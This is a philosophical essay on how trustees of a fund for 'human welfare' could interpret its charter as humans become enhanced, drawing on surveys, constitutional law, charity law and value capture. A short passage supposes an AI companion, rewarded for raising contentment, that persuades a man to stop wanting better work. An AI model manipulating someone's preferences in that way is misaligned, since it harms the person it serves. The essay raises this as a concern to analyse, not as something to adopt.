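Knobe, Prasada and Newman concluded from an experiment that some concepts have two criteria, one descriptive, such as doing experiments, and one normative, such as caring about the truth. Their participants read about George, who runs experiments and analyses data for a living but has no interest in finding the right answers. They then rated two statements on a seven-point scale: that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one. For words like "scientist", average ratings of both statements were just above the midpoint. For words like "pharmacist", participants agreed with the first statement and disagreed with the second.

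Ben Phillips found a similar pattern for "human" in *'They're Not True Humans'*. In one experiment, 413 people read about a kind or cruel character who was either a member of our species or an alien, then rated how natural a statement about the character sounded, from 1 to 7. The statement that a sadistic killer who belongs to our species is "not a true human after all" averaged 4.41, and the statement that a kind alien *is* a true human after all averaged 4.71. These averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4, so many participants must have found the statements odd.

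In another of his experiments, 700 participants each read about a man who completely lacked some trait. Saying that he was not a true human sounded most natural when he lacked morals (4.03) or emotions (3.83), and much less natural when he lacked intelligence (about 2.75). The experiment only tested deficits, so the results don't show what participants would have said about someone far more intelligent than usual. But they suggest that intelligence matters much less than character and feeling to this use of "human".

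That helps to interpret a 2019 study by Noah Castelo, Bernd Schmitt and Miklos Sarvary, *Human or Robot?*, which was directly about cognitive enhancement. Participants thought people who used technology to raise their mental abilities above normal were less capable of emotion and more like robots. They did not think this when the same products restored lost abilities. If Ben Phillips is right about how much emotion matters, enhanced people may seem less human mainly because others expect them to be cold. The trustees could check that expectation by spending time with some enhanced people.

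The normative sense also calls for care because it can be used to deny people moral standing. Phillips quotes a woman from a mob that killed three Roma people in a Romanian village in 1993, who said she was not guilty of murder because Gypsies "are not really people". He thinks people who talk this way know that their victims belong to the species but deny that they are human in the moral sense. A trustee who excluded enhanced people from the fund because they were "not truly human" would be using the word in the same way, even if he meant them no harm.

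Phillips and Plunkett doubt that the two criteria belong to special concepts. They ran three studies with 100 participants each. One tested ten words, including "artist". Some participants read that a group of artists was gossiping about whether Greg, who paints fashionable pictures purely for money, counted as an artist. Others read that tax lawyers had to decide the same thing to work out which colleague should handle his case. The descriptions of Greg and the other examples were the same in both versions. When the normative criterion mattered to the conversation, as it did to the artists, average agreement across the ten words was 54 out of 100 that the word applied and 49 that it did not. When the criterion was irrelevant, as it was to the lawyers, the averages were 59 and 42. In another study, new stories produced the same pattern of agreement, both that a word applied and that it did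 not, for ordinary terms such as "table of contents". Phillips and Plunkett suggest that people adjust how they apply words to suit the purpose of the conversation. If so, trustees allocating medical care are closer to the tax lawyers, and what "true humanity" means in a eulogy is no guide to who qualifies.

For "welfare", the closest experiments are on the word "happy". In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues recruited almost 600 people, about half of them through academic mailing lists, to read about characters who felt good, rarely felt bad and were highly satisfied with their lives. People who read a single story rated their agreement that the character was happy at 6.34 out of 7 when the character was morally good and 5.44 when the character was morally bad. Experts on happiness showed the same effect. In a further study of 203 people, morality affected ratings of whether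 the character was happy (6.59 against 5.87) but hardly affected ratings of whether the character felt good (6.60 against 6.57). Simple dislike does not explain the results well, because 201 other participants rated a violent white supremacist as slightly happier than a shallow liar.

Kneer and Haybron looked at the same data person by person. Among participants who had read about both a good and a bad character, 67% rated the two as equally happy, so the difference in the averages came from a minority. Many in that minority explained that the bad character must be mentally ill, or that a thief who stole to buy drink must be an unhappy alcoholic. Kneer and Haybron therefore ran a new experiment with 164 people, using wrongdoers whose societies approved of them, such as a cheerful slave owner in the American South. About four in five participants rated the wrongdoer exactly as happy as a decent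 person in the same society. This is good evidence that most people don't treat morality as part of what "happy" means. "Welfare" may be different, since a cheerful person can still be missing something important.

Results like these are evidence against a trustee who claims that nobody would call a being from another species human, or that everyone thinks happiness requires virtue. They also show how easily a word's use shifts with context, which is a reason to study the charter's context first. But the participants were judging short stories about strangers, and they might use the words differently after living next door to enhanced people for twenty years. Nor can a survey show that enhanced music is good for those who hear it. If Putnam is right, everyone in 1750 could have agreed about which liquids were water and still been wrong, and people may be wrong about welfare in much the same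 way.

### Answers the founders could recognise

The trustees can test a new use of a word by asking whether the founders, after hearing the reasons for it, would recognise it as an answer to their own question. That question was roughly how to make people's lives go better for those people. Someone who says that a new kind of music does this for enhanced listeners has answered it, and so has a hedonist who says that only the pleasure of listening counts. The founders could understand both answers and still think one of them was wrong.

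Not every proposal for humanity's future aims at human welfare. Ted Chu's book *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), which Blackford criticises, argues that peace, prosperity and human happiness are worth pursuing only as means to a larger cosmic purpose, which includes creating non-biological beings to carry evolution forward. Chu asks openly whether there is a higher goal than the individual's welfare. Whether or not he is right, he is clear that he is proposing a different goal. A trustee who funded the creation of such beings for that purpose would not be spending the money on human welfare.

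The founders could easily recognise their great-grandchildren as human, whatever those children could hear or remember. They would probably be baffled by a trustee who cut off a family because its members could no longer have children with the neighbours. Aliens are a harder case, because the founders might say they had never considered them, and the charter's wording would then leave the trustees to decide. Minds copied onto computers fall somewhere in between. The founders might recognise a copy that remembered being their granddaughter but not know how to classify one that had been edited for a thousand years.

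The test can fail when a word's meaning changes slowly. "Meat" went from meaning food to meaning flesh without any generation losing track of what its parents meant. Enhanced people could likewise adjust "welfare" a little at a time, with each generation recognising the previous one's question, until the word covered something the founders had never asked about. The trustees should therefore compare each new use with the founders' original question, as well as with the previous trustees' interpretation of it.

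## How an earlier text can bind later interpreters

A three-word charter does not oblige the trustees to return to the founders' original question, but the founders could have drafted it to bind the trustees more tightly. For centuries, drafters of wills and constitutions have tried several ways of limiting what other people can do when applying these texts long after the drafters have died.

### Listing the beneficiaries and the goods

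The founders could have left the trustees very little to interpret. Suppose the charter had said the money could buy only medical care, clean water and schooling, and only for people with unmodified minds. The trustees could still choose which clinic to build and how much to spend on each of the three. But they could not pay for the music in option B, however much it helped people, and they would have to turn away an enhanced child with pneumonia.

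A text that lists what it covers works only as long as those things exist. *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*, a Massachusetts judgment of 1867, describes several English charities that ran out of beneficiaries. In 1723 Thomas Betton left money to the Ironmongers' Company of London, told it to spend half the income on freeing British slaves in Turkey or Barbary, and expressly forbade any use of the income that he had not listed. The company found few such slaves for a century, the money piled up, and the courts eventually gave that half to charity schools in England and Wales. Queen Elizabeth founded a hospital for forty lepers. When leprosy had almost disappeared from England and only three members remained, the Lord Chancellor approved a plan to spend the revenues on a general infirmary, which had to give preference to any lepers who applied.

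The fund would face the same problem if every baseline human became enhanced. A list also contains words that somebody has to interpret. If surgeons performed enhancements in ordinary hospitals, a trustee could argue that option C was medical care, and its recipients would have unmodified minds on the day they applied.

### An open concept with a fixed meaning

The founders chose a general concept, welfare, and left later readers to work out what it consists of. Those readers can therefore adopt a better theory of what benefits people, but they cannot replace welfare with another goal. The American Constitution contains similarly general phrases, such as "cruel and unusual punishment", and legal scholars have argued for decades about how far these bind judges.

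In *The Fixation Thesis*, Solum (2015) defends one of the two core ideas of originalism, that the meaning of a constitutional provision becomes fixed when people frame and ratify it. He compares a provision to a letter from the thirteenth century. To understand the letter, we need to know what its words meant at the time and who wrote it, since a baron preparing for war might mean something different from a bishop who wrote the same sentence. One of his constitutional examples is "domestic violence", which the framers used for riots and rebellions within a state. A reader who took the phrase to mean violence in the home would misunderstand them.

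Originalism's other core idea is that judges and officials should keep to this fixed meaning. Originalists disagree about how closely, but Solum thinks nearly all of them would accept at least that legal doctrine must not contradict what the text communicates and that every part of the text must have some effect.

Solum distinguishes *interpretation*, which discovers what a text communicates, from *construction*, which decides what legal effect to give it. Interpretation depends on historical facts, whereas construction needs reasons about what people ought to do. Even when a text is so clear that construction seems automatic, we need a reason to obey it. For example, the Constitution gives each state two senators, and one reason to follow that rule is that the people adopted the Constitution democratically. In other places, which Solum calls "construction zones", the text is vague or has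 gaps, and the historical facts don't fully answer the question.

The trustees can establish by interpretation that "welfare" meant how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Spending the money on raising everyone's score on a brain scan would contradict the text, and spending it all on a home for cats would leave the word "human" with no effect. But facts about the founders' language don't settle the choice between options A, B and C. Some originalists would handle such cases with a default rule, such as deferring to elected officials when the constitution is unclear. The fund's default could be to spend on goods that both baseline and enhanced people recognise, until the trustees agree about the rest.

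Other scholars doubt that history fixes as much as originalists suppose. *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning* accepts that "two" means two, but argues that the founding generation often disagreed about what a provision meant, leaving no single correct and determinate meaning for later readers to find. The same could easily be true of the charter. If one founder thought welfare was pleasure and her brother thought it was virtue, the family fixed only the concept. *The "Fixation Thesis" and Other Falsehoods* (2020) opens with a remark by the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer that the law becomes concrete only "in all its applications". That seems wrong about the number of senators but more plausible about welfare, since the family may never have considered what the word required in a particular case until they had to make a grant.

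David Strauss, in *The Living Constitution* (2010), argues that American constitutional law has developed mainly through precedent, much as the common law has. Judges start from earlier decisions and depart from them cautiously, when experience or fairness gives them reason to. Strauss still thinks the text matters, especially on questions such as the length of a president's term, where it is more important to have a settled answer than the best one. This conflicts with originalism less than it appears. According to Solum, someone who wants constitutional law to evolve can accept that the text's meaning is fixed but hold that it need not constrain judges, or that it leaves them plenty of room.

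If the trustees followed Strauss, they would ask what earlier boards had funded and make small adjustments. A board that had always paid for concerts for baseline humans might extend the grants to slightly enhanced listeners, and a later board might extend them further. This would prevent sudden changes and let the trustees learn from their mistakes. But each board would judge its grants mainly by those of the board before it.

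### Redirecting a trust when its beneficiaries change

The Massachusetts judgment concerned the will of Francis Jackson, a Boston opponent of slavery who died in 1861. He left $10,000 to trustees, including William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, for books, speeches and newspapers to turn public opinion against slavery and so end it. He left them another $2,000 to help people who had escaped from slavery. While the judges were still deciding whether these gifts were valid, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Lawyers for some of the heirs argued that Jackson's purpose had been to free the slaves, not to educate or feed them, and that this purpose had now been achieved.

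The court applied the rule that lawyers call cy-près, from a law-French phrase meaning "as near as possible". It works as follows:

1. The donor gives money for a charitable purpose that is lawful when he dies.
2. He does not restrict the gift to one institution or one way of pursuing the purpose.
3. A later change makes it impractical or illegal to follow his directions.
4. The court keeps the money in charitable use and applies it as near to his directions as possible, so as to carry out his general intention.

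If trustees can still follow the donor's directions, the court may not change them just because another use seems wiser or more convenient.

In the court's view, Jackson's immediate purpose was the moral education of the public and his ultimate aim was to better the condition of Black people in America. Abolition had not fully achieved either, and the judges observed that the people it had freed still greatly needed education and other help.

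Four of Jackson's seven trustees wanted to divide the larger fund between an organisation that ran schools for freed people and the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper now campaigning for equal political rights. The other three wanted all of it for the schools. An official of the court advised that educating emancipated slaves was the purpose nearest to emancipating them, and the judges gave the schools the whole fund. What remained of the smaller gift, $1,049.90, went to poor people of African descent in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery. The same four trustees still wanted to limit the schools to $5,000, but in *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869) the court unanimously held that the money had to support the schools.

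Emancipation changed the legal status of the people Jackson wanted to help, but they were the same people and still needed help. Similarly, if every baseline human became enhanced, a court could continue to apply a charter for "unmodified people" to them. The rule would not justify diverting money to enhanced people's concerns while some baseline humans still lacked medical care, because the trustees could still follow the original directions.

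The rule is least predictable when a court has to decide which purpose is nearest. In 1670 Lady Mico left £1,000 to redeem poor slaves, which was also the first purpose of Betton's gift. When slavery ended in the British colonies, a court spent her fund on schools for the people freed there. Betton's money went to schools in England and Wales. The judges had reasons for the difference, since Betton had also named charity schools in his will and Lady Mico had not restricted which slaves she meant. Still, nobody could have predicted either result just from knowing that the donors wanted to free slaves.

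Whether a donor's purpose is ever complete can depend on how generally a court describes it. The Massachusetts judges wrote that the sentiment behind abolition would be worth spreading for as long as people were selfish and cruel. By that description, Jackson's purpose would never be complete. A donor who wants to avoid this can say when the trust should end. Jackson did this in a third gift, of $5,000, which his trustees were to use to campaign for women's rights until women had the same rights as men. That gift failed anyway, because the court held that a gift to change the law was not a charity.

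### Changing the words openly

Founders can also let later people rewrite the text under strict conditions. Article 79 of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, translated into English in Constitute's *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*, lets the legislature amend the Basic Law only by passing a law that expressly changes or adds to its words. The amendment needs the support of two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states. People who think the constitution is wrong may therefore persuade others to alter it, but they may not pass a law that contradicts it and leave its words unchanged.

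The fund's founders could have required the trustees to amend the charter whenever they wanted to change its meaning. The trustees would then have had to write "including people with enhanced minds" and vote on it, so opponents would have had specific wording to object to. But a board that can't win the vote may get the same result by interpretation, and the harder the charter is to amend, the more tempting this becomes. A very easy amendment procedure removes the temptation but hardly binds anyone.

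If two thirds of the trustees could amend the charter, baseline humans would lose their veto once more than two thirds of the board was enhanced. The founders could follow the German example and require approval from two thirds of the baseline trustees and two thirds of the enhanced ones. This would protect baseline humans as long as any of them served on the board, but it would also let a handful of baseline trustees obstruct a large enhanced population forever. Limiting their veto to changes that affected baseline humans would be safer.

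### Clauses that no majority may amend

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into federal states, the principle that the states take part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which protect human dignity and democracy, among other things. Later legislators may debate what these principles require and may strengthen their protection, but they may not abolish them, even by a unanimous vote.

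The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009) shows how judges apply the clause. The court allowed Germany to approve a treaty that gave the European Union more powers, on the condition that the German parliament received stronger rights. It also held that Germany could join a European federal state only if the people first adopted a new constitution, because they had never authorised their representatives to give up the principles in Article 79(3). The court said it would itself check that European measures respected those principles.

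So even with this clause, the people can replace the whole constitution, and judges can change what the clause protects by reading it more broadly or more narrowly. Niedobitek (2009) notes that, in the court's view, the clause protects Germany's existence as a sovereign state, although Article 79(3) doesn't mention sovereignty. Whether or not the court was right, an unamendable clause takes power from the legislature and gives much of it to whoever interprets the clause. Article 79(3) also isn't on its own list of protected things, so someone might try to repeal it first and then amend what it used to protect, though a court would probably see this as evasion.

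An unamendable line in the charter, such as "no grant may reduce anyone's capacity to reason or to care for others", would rule out a programme for breeding contented, stunted people. But the trustees would still have to decide what counted as caring for others, and minds very unlike the founders' might disagree about that. The protection of human dignity in Article 1 of the German constitution raises a similar difficulty. If enhanced Germans asked whether the article covered them, the answer would depend on what "human" means there, which the ban on amending it does not settle.

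### Preserving someone to ask

A text can't answer questions, so the founders might have preferred to leave behind someone who could. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that this would be possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They point out that we can no longer tell what the Bible's writers would have thought about moral dilemmas that new technologies raise, because they recorded too few of their views. With AGI, people might learn to emulate a whole human brain on a computer, and could then ask the emulated mind what it thought. If that proved impossible, they could build an AI system that had discussed the founders' values with them in detail, including many borderline cases.

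Storing such a mind accurately is the easier part. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go by the majority wherever they differ. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. The copies would have to be in different places, because a fire could destroy every copy in a building.

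Even a perfectly stored mind may not remain a stable interpreter, because its values may change as it learns. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restarting the original mind for each difficult question and telling it only what it needs to know. That briefing could itself influence the answer, so they would brief several copies in different ways, let some copies advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the question. They are more confident that the storage would work than that this process would prevent every kind of drift.

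Suppose the family had preserved one founder, Ruth. The trustees ask her whether a great-grandchild with a vastly improved memory is human in the sense the family meant. Her answer gives them information they couldn't find in a dictionary, but she can't speak for her brother if he understood the charter differently. Solum's distinction also limits her role, since being an excellent witness to what the family meant doesn't give her authority over every decision the text left open.

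The music in option B is much harder for Ruth to judge, because no human has heard anything like it. If the trustees describe it as resembling Mozart but far better, she will judge whatever she imagines, which may be nothing like the music. If they enhance a copy of her until it can hear the music properly, its answer may reflect tastes that the enhancement created. If the trustees enhanced several copies by different methods and the copies disagreed, that would be good evidence that Ruth's original values don't settle the question. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they do, since every method might have changed the copies in the same direction.

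The trustees could also decide not to ask. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a very cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from questions that their original values can't clearly answer, and accept a safe but imperfect decision. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical and technological progress to prevent such questions from arising. The three authors hope that few institutions would refuse to do philosophy. It would be absurd for the fund to stop people composing new music just because Ruth couldn't judge it.

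### How small changes add up

Even a perfectly preserved charter gives little protection if each board of trustees consults only the previous board's reading. Suppose the founders' understanding of welfare consisted of 100 equally important points, and that each new reading keeps 95% of whatever its predecessor had kept. After *n* readings, the share of the original that remains is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

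| Number of readings | Share of the original left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

No board has made a large change, yet nearly two thirds of the founders' understanding has been lost. If the charter also required every reading to keep at least 80% of the original understanding, the fourth reading would pass with 81%, but the fifth would fail with 77%. The fifth board would then have to keep the fourth reading, restore something that earlier boards dropped, or amend the charter openly.

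The figures assume that people can count the points in an understanding of welfare, that every reading loses the same proportion, that nobody restores a lost point, and that new points don't make up for old ones. If each board worked from the founders' understanding and missed 5% of it, the twentieth reading would be as accurate as the first. But if each board works from the previous board's reading, greater care only delays the problem. Even if each reading kept 99%, the 80% rule would stop the chain after 22 readings.

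The rule treats all the points alike, so a board could keep 80 of them and drop the most important one, perhaps that welfare must be good *for* the person concerned. Corrections also count as losses under the rule. If 25 of the founders' 100 points were false beliefs, like the old belief that newborns feel no pain, a board that corrected them all would keep only 75 and break the rule. A sensible version would therefore require trustees to explain each departure from the original, and would specify a few points that every reading must keep.

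### Whether the dead may bind the living

All these devices rest on the assumption that founders have some right to limit what later people do. Jefferson denied this in a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living" (they may use and enjoy it during their lives) and that the dead have no power over it. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19. He concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

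Jefferson applied this to charities too. He thought the living could change the use of land that people had given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges. On his view, a legislature could redirect a charity's fund whatever its charter said. The trustees still could not use the fund as they liked, because he held that a dead person's property returns to society, not to whoever manages it.

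Jefferson denied that the living consent to old laws merely because they can repeal them. Repeal is hard, he argued, because representation is unequal and factions and bribery get in the way, so a bad law may survive although most people oppose it. The case for consent is even weaker for an unamendable clause, which the living have no ordinary power to repeal.

Jefferson's limit on how long a law should last depends on how long people live. If adults lived for about a thousand years on average, as in Bostrom's estimate for a world without lethal diseases, and had the same chance of dying every year, it would take nearly 700 years for half of them to die. By Jefferson's reasoning, their laws could last that long, and someone born in the second century of such a law might reasonably feel that an earlier generation still controlled the world.

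In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that the living inherit the improvements the dead made as well as the earth itself, and owe something in return. If a generation borrowed to repel an invasion whose effects would have lasted for centuries, he thought it fair to ask its descendants to help repay the loan, provided they did not owe more than they had gained. He also feared that if every law expired on a known date, property rights would lapse too and people would fight over what came next. He preferred to infer that people consent to existing laws unless they explicitly object.

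Madison's argument partly supports the fund's founders. The trustees have money to spend only because the family left it, so it seems fair for them to respect the family's wishes. But enhanced people who never received a grant have gained nothing from the fund, so by this argument they owe the founders nothing. It is also hard to infer that people consent to the charter when they can't change it, however strongly they object.

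A better reason for some binding is that it can protect later people from one another. Jefferson wanted France to declare in its constitution that no generation could run up debts it would not live to repay. Madison doubted the general doctrine but liked this use of it as a "salutary curb" on the living. If the first trustees could spend all the capital, nothing would be left for people born later. Similarly, if an early board could fund a programme that left children unable to question how they lived, those children could never repeal it.

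A rule against either of these would limit one generation in order to leave choices open to the next. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest that an institution might resist every kind of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. A rule that nobody may ever pay for enhanced music is different, because it protects only the founders' taste. Jefferson's objection defeats that rule, but he would have less reason to object to a ban on spending the capital, since people who hold the earth in usufruct are supposed to pass it on.

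## How a commitment can keep its words and lose its content

Suppose the founders had foreseen some of these disputes and written in the charter that the trustees must keep average human welfare at 6 out of 10 or above. The population now has sixty unmodified people, each with a welfare of 4, and forty enhanced people, each with a welfare of 8. The average is 5.6, so the trustees are in breach.

The fund could comply honestly with a small improvement, since raising each unmodified person from 4 to 4.7 would bring the average just above 6. But clinics and schools cost money, and the board has cheaper ways to reach the target. The four described below don't improve anybody's circumstances. They satisfy the charter's words while losing what the founders wrote those words to protect, which we can call hollowing out.

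| Route | What the board does | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow who is human | Stops counting thirty of the unmodified people | 6.3 |
| Thin out welfare | Counts contentment and ignores agency | 6.8 |
| Alter the people | Changes the sixty so that they want less and score 7 | 7.4 |
| Change the judge | Asks only the enhanced, who rate everyone's life at 7 | 7.0 |

### Counting fewer people

If the board leaves out thirty unmodified people, the other seventy score 440 in total, an average of 6.3. Leaving out only twenty would bring the average to exactly 6. To exclude them, the board might say that "human" refers to beings with certain capacities, and then set a reasoning test that the twenty slowest people fail.

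Official statistics can improve in a similar way without anyone meaning to deceive. The headline unemployment rate in the United States leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it can fall when a laid-off miner stops looking for another job. There are respectable reasons for that definition, and the government also publishes a broader figure that includes discouraged workers. The board's reasoning test, by contrast, serves only to remove people whose lives are going badly.

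This route works so well because the founders chose an average. If they had required a welfare of at least 6 for *each* human, excluding twenty or thirty people from the count would not have helped the board. It would have had to declare that none of the sixty was human, which is much harder to do quietly.

### Measuring less of what matters

Suppose the board's welfare score is the average of a contentment score and an agency score, where agency means how far a person directs her own life. The unmodified people score 6 for contentment and 2 for agency, and the enhanced people score 8 for both. If the board drops agency, the average welfare score across both groups rises to 6.8. Cutting agency's weight from a half to a third would be enough to bring that average to 6.

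This can happen without anyone arguing that agency is worthless. A questionnaire can measure contentment in ten minutes, but finding out how far someone runs her own life takes long interviews and some judgement. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes what tends to follow: a person or group starts with rich or still developing values, an institution or device offers a simplified version, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to them. For example, on a long-planned European holiday, two friends of Nguyen's relative refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits.

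Governments can do the same. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee responsible for the index explained in a long report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to move up the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it.

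Nguyen also describes a less visible form, "application capture". An academic may still say she cares about truth and understanding but judge each of her articles by its citation count. Her stated values haven't changed, but she now applies them using a metric. The same could easily happen to the board. Its annual report might define welfare as contentment and agency every year while the committee that made the grants looked only at contentment, and checking the report's wording would not reveal the change.

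The trustees can still measure welfare. Nguyen distinguishes capture from the controlled use of a proxy, in which people regularly ask whether the number still serves what they care about and drop it if it doesn't. He also grants that capture has benefits, since clear targets motivate people and are easy to justify to others. The main problem he identifies is that the measure may not suit the person using it. When he took up rock climbing, he was miserable trying to advance up the standard difficulty scale. He began to enjoy it when he looked for elegant climbs instead. Someone who adopts an institution's measure unaltered never makes that kind of adjustment, even if she adopted it willingly.

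Nora Ammann, who proposed self-determination as a test of legitimate value change, uses related work by Nguyen to explain why the loss can be hard to reverse. An explicit measure directs people's attention, so they gradually stop noticing what it leaves out. She expects AI systems to strengthen this effect. A recruiter who reads job applications herself may discover she wants a quality the firm never thought to list, but a system that ranks applicants by the listed criteria will ignore that quality. If the trustees looked only at contentment for twenty years, they might no longer see what was wrong with somebody else making all of a contented person's decisions.

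Small changes along different routes can also add up. Suppose the board leaves out ten unmodified people and gives agency 40% of the weight instead of half. Either change alone would raise the average only to about 5.8, but together they would raise it to exactly 6. A trustee who considered each change separately might think both too small to matter and approve them.

### Changing people until they are satisfied

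The board could leave the definitions alone and change the sixty unmodified people instead. If they came to want less and their scores rose to 7, the average would be 7.4, the highest figure in the table. A charter that measured welfare purely by satisfied desires would give no grounds for objecting to this.

In *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) uses La Fontaine's fable to show what is wrong with using want satisfaction as the test of welfare. A hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are unripe. By that test, he loses nothing by going without, because he doesn't think they are worth eating. But he thinks so only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

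He uses "adaptive" narrowly, for preferences that change without the person's control or awareness. The term excludes desires that someone else deliberately produces and desires that a person cultivates in herself, as a Buddhist might. If the board put a drug in the water, it would be manipulating people. If the sixty gave up hoping for a clinic, their preferences would be adaptive. The average would rise either way, but in the second case the trustees would only have to wait.

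In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum reports an example that the economist Amartya Sen found in a survey from 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Researchers near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health, and 45.6% of the widowers called it ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows. A board that relied on these answers would have sent its doctors to the men, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care.

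Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they washed more often, protected their food from flies, and protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Their lives had improved, but their discontent had risen sharply, so a board that tracked contentment would have recorded the programme as a failure.

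But she thinks Elster condemns too much. Most children who want to fly like birds drop the idea and are probably better off for it, and she herself once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. These people also adjusted their wants to what they could get. She argues that we need an account of which goods people have a right to in order to explain why the women's adjustment was bad and hers was not. This is a strong objection, and it means the fund's board can't rely on a theory of welfare that appeals only to desires to decide which lowered expectations to worry about.

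Serene Khader's test, described in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, is narrower. She calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for that person's flourishing, and is one we don't think the person would have formed in better conditions. An unmodified man's indifference to clean water may well meet all three criteria, but his indifference to posthuman music doesn't meet the first, because people flourished without that music for thousands of years. Enhanced trustees therefore can't dismiss his satisfaction as sour grapes just because he lacks something they enjoy.

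Khader also warns against mistaking practical obstacles for psychological ones. A woman who never applies to a clinic may want treatment badly but live two days' walk away. LibreTexts reports mixed evidence on how common adaptation is. A study of people born in Britain in 1970 found that their aspirations depended on their social and economic background, but a review of research in poorer countries found only limited support for adaptation. The trustees should investigate before concluding either that contented people have been fooled or that they need nothing.

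### Changing who decides what counts as good

On the fourth route, the board asks only the forty enhanced people, and they rate everyone's life at 7. They lower their own rating from 8 to do so, which makes their answers look impartial. Perhaps they think 7 is generous for an unmodified person, given how little such a person can expect. The board could cite Mill to defend its choice of judges, since the enhanced seem to know both kinds of life, but the sixty unmodified people know something about their own lives that the forty may have forgotten.

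The writer C. S. Lewis imagined a society that altered people and judges together. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argues that humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others. Someone who can pay for an aeroplane ticket does not become stronger, because those who own the aeroplane can refuse to carry him. Breeding and education extend this power over time, since they let one generation shape the next. His argument continues roughly as follows:

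1. Some generation may learn to give its descendants whatever character and values it likes.
2. All later people will then be weaker, however good their machines, because that generation has decided in advance how they will use them.
3. A small group within that generation, whom he calls the Conditioners, will make the decisions.
4. The Conditioners can produce several different ideas of "good" in people, so they can't use any of those ideas to choose between them.
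5. They will therefore act on whatever impulses they happen to have.

Parents and teachers have always tried to shape children, but C. S. Lewis thinks they used to be bound by the morality they taught. He compares them to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who make birds one way or another for purposes the birds know nothing about. He doesn't assume that the Conditioners are cruel or that the people they make are unhappy, so those people might report very high welfare in a survey.

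The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks C. S. Lewis's book is wrong about many things but takes its central worry seriously. He points out that even a democratic process that included everyone alive would involve only a tiny share of the people whose values it might settle. He also separates two cases that Lewis tends to treat as one. If there is an objective morality, the Conditioners may violate it, or follow it only because they feel like it. If there isn't one, it is much less clear what they are doing wrong, and Carlsmith thinks Lewis never properly faces that possibility.

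Step 4 is the weak point. A mother can believe that evolution gave her her love for her children, and even that a surgeon could remove it, without coming to regard it as one impulse among many. Similarly, the Conditioners could choose by the values they already have. But even without step 4, the argument is a problem for the board. If the trustees decide both what people will be like and what standard those people will use, the people's satisfaction shows only that the trustees made the two match.

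### AI systems that help to form preferences

Some recent work on AI concerns the same combination. Großmann gives an example of how AI may change the values people use to judge it. People who deal every day with systems that act on their own initiative may become more willing to accept such initiative, and then find nothing wrong with systems that take more of it.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI designers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets. They review research suggesting that people form many of their preferences through what they do, whom they meet and even how researchers question them. In one classic finding, people liked a medical treatment more when they heard the proportion of patients who survived than when they heard the proportion who died, although the probabilities were identical. The board could therefore move its average a little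 just by rewording its questionnaire. In another study, researchers added simple automated agents to a social network to encourage cooperation between selected pairs of people, and cooperation increased across the whole network.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how a system influences people's preferences over time. The preferences should remain coherent and rest on accurate beliefs, people should endorse them on reflection, and the system shouldn't manipulate anyone. These are sensible aims, but they would give a lot of power to whoever decided which changes counted as coherent or well informed. Suppose the board gave each of the sixty an AI companion and rewarded it for raising contentment. The companion could help a man find better work, or it could persuade him to stop wanting better work and to approve of that change on reflection.

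### Losing welfare through competition

So far, somebody has benefited from each change or at least chosen it. In his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom describes how a society could lose most of what makes life worth living even though nobody wanted that. He argues against the assumption that evolution, which produced human minds, will keep producing things we value.

Bostrom imagines a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves quickly. In one scenario, they save effort by handing over more and more mental tasks to standard components. Each step makes them more productive, but eventually no conscious mind is left, only efficient combinations of components. In another scenario, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggests that humour, music, dancing and art may have evolved partly because they were hard-to-fake displays of ability.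 If a mind could instead prove its abilities by letting others inspect it, minds that spent time on such things might lose out to those that didn't.

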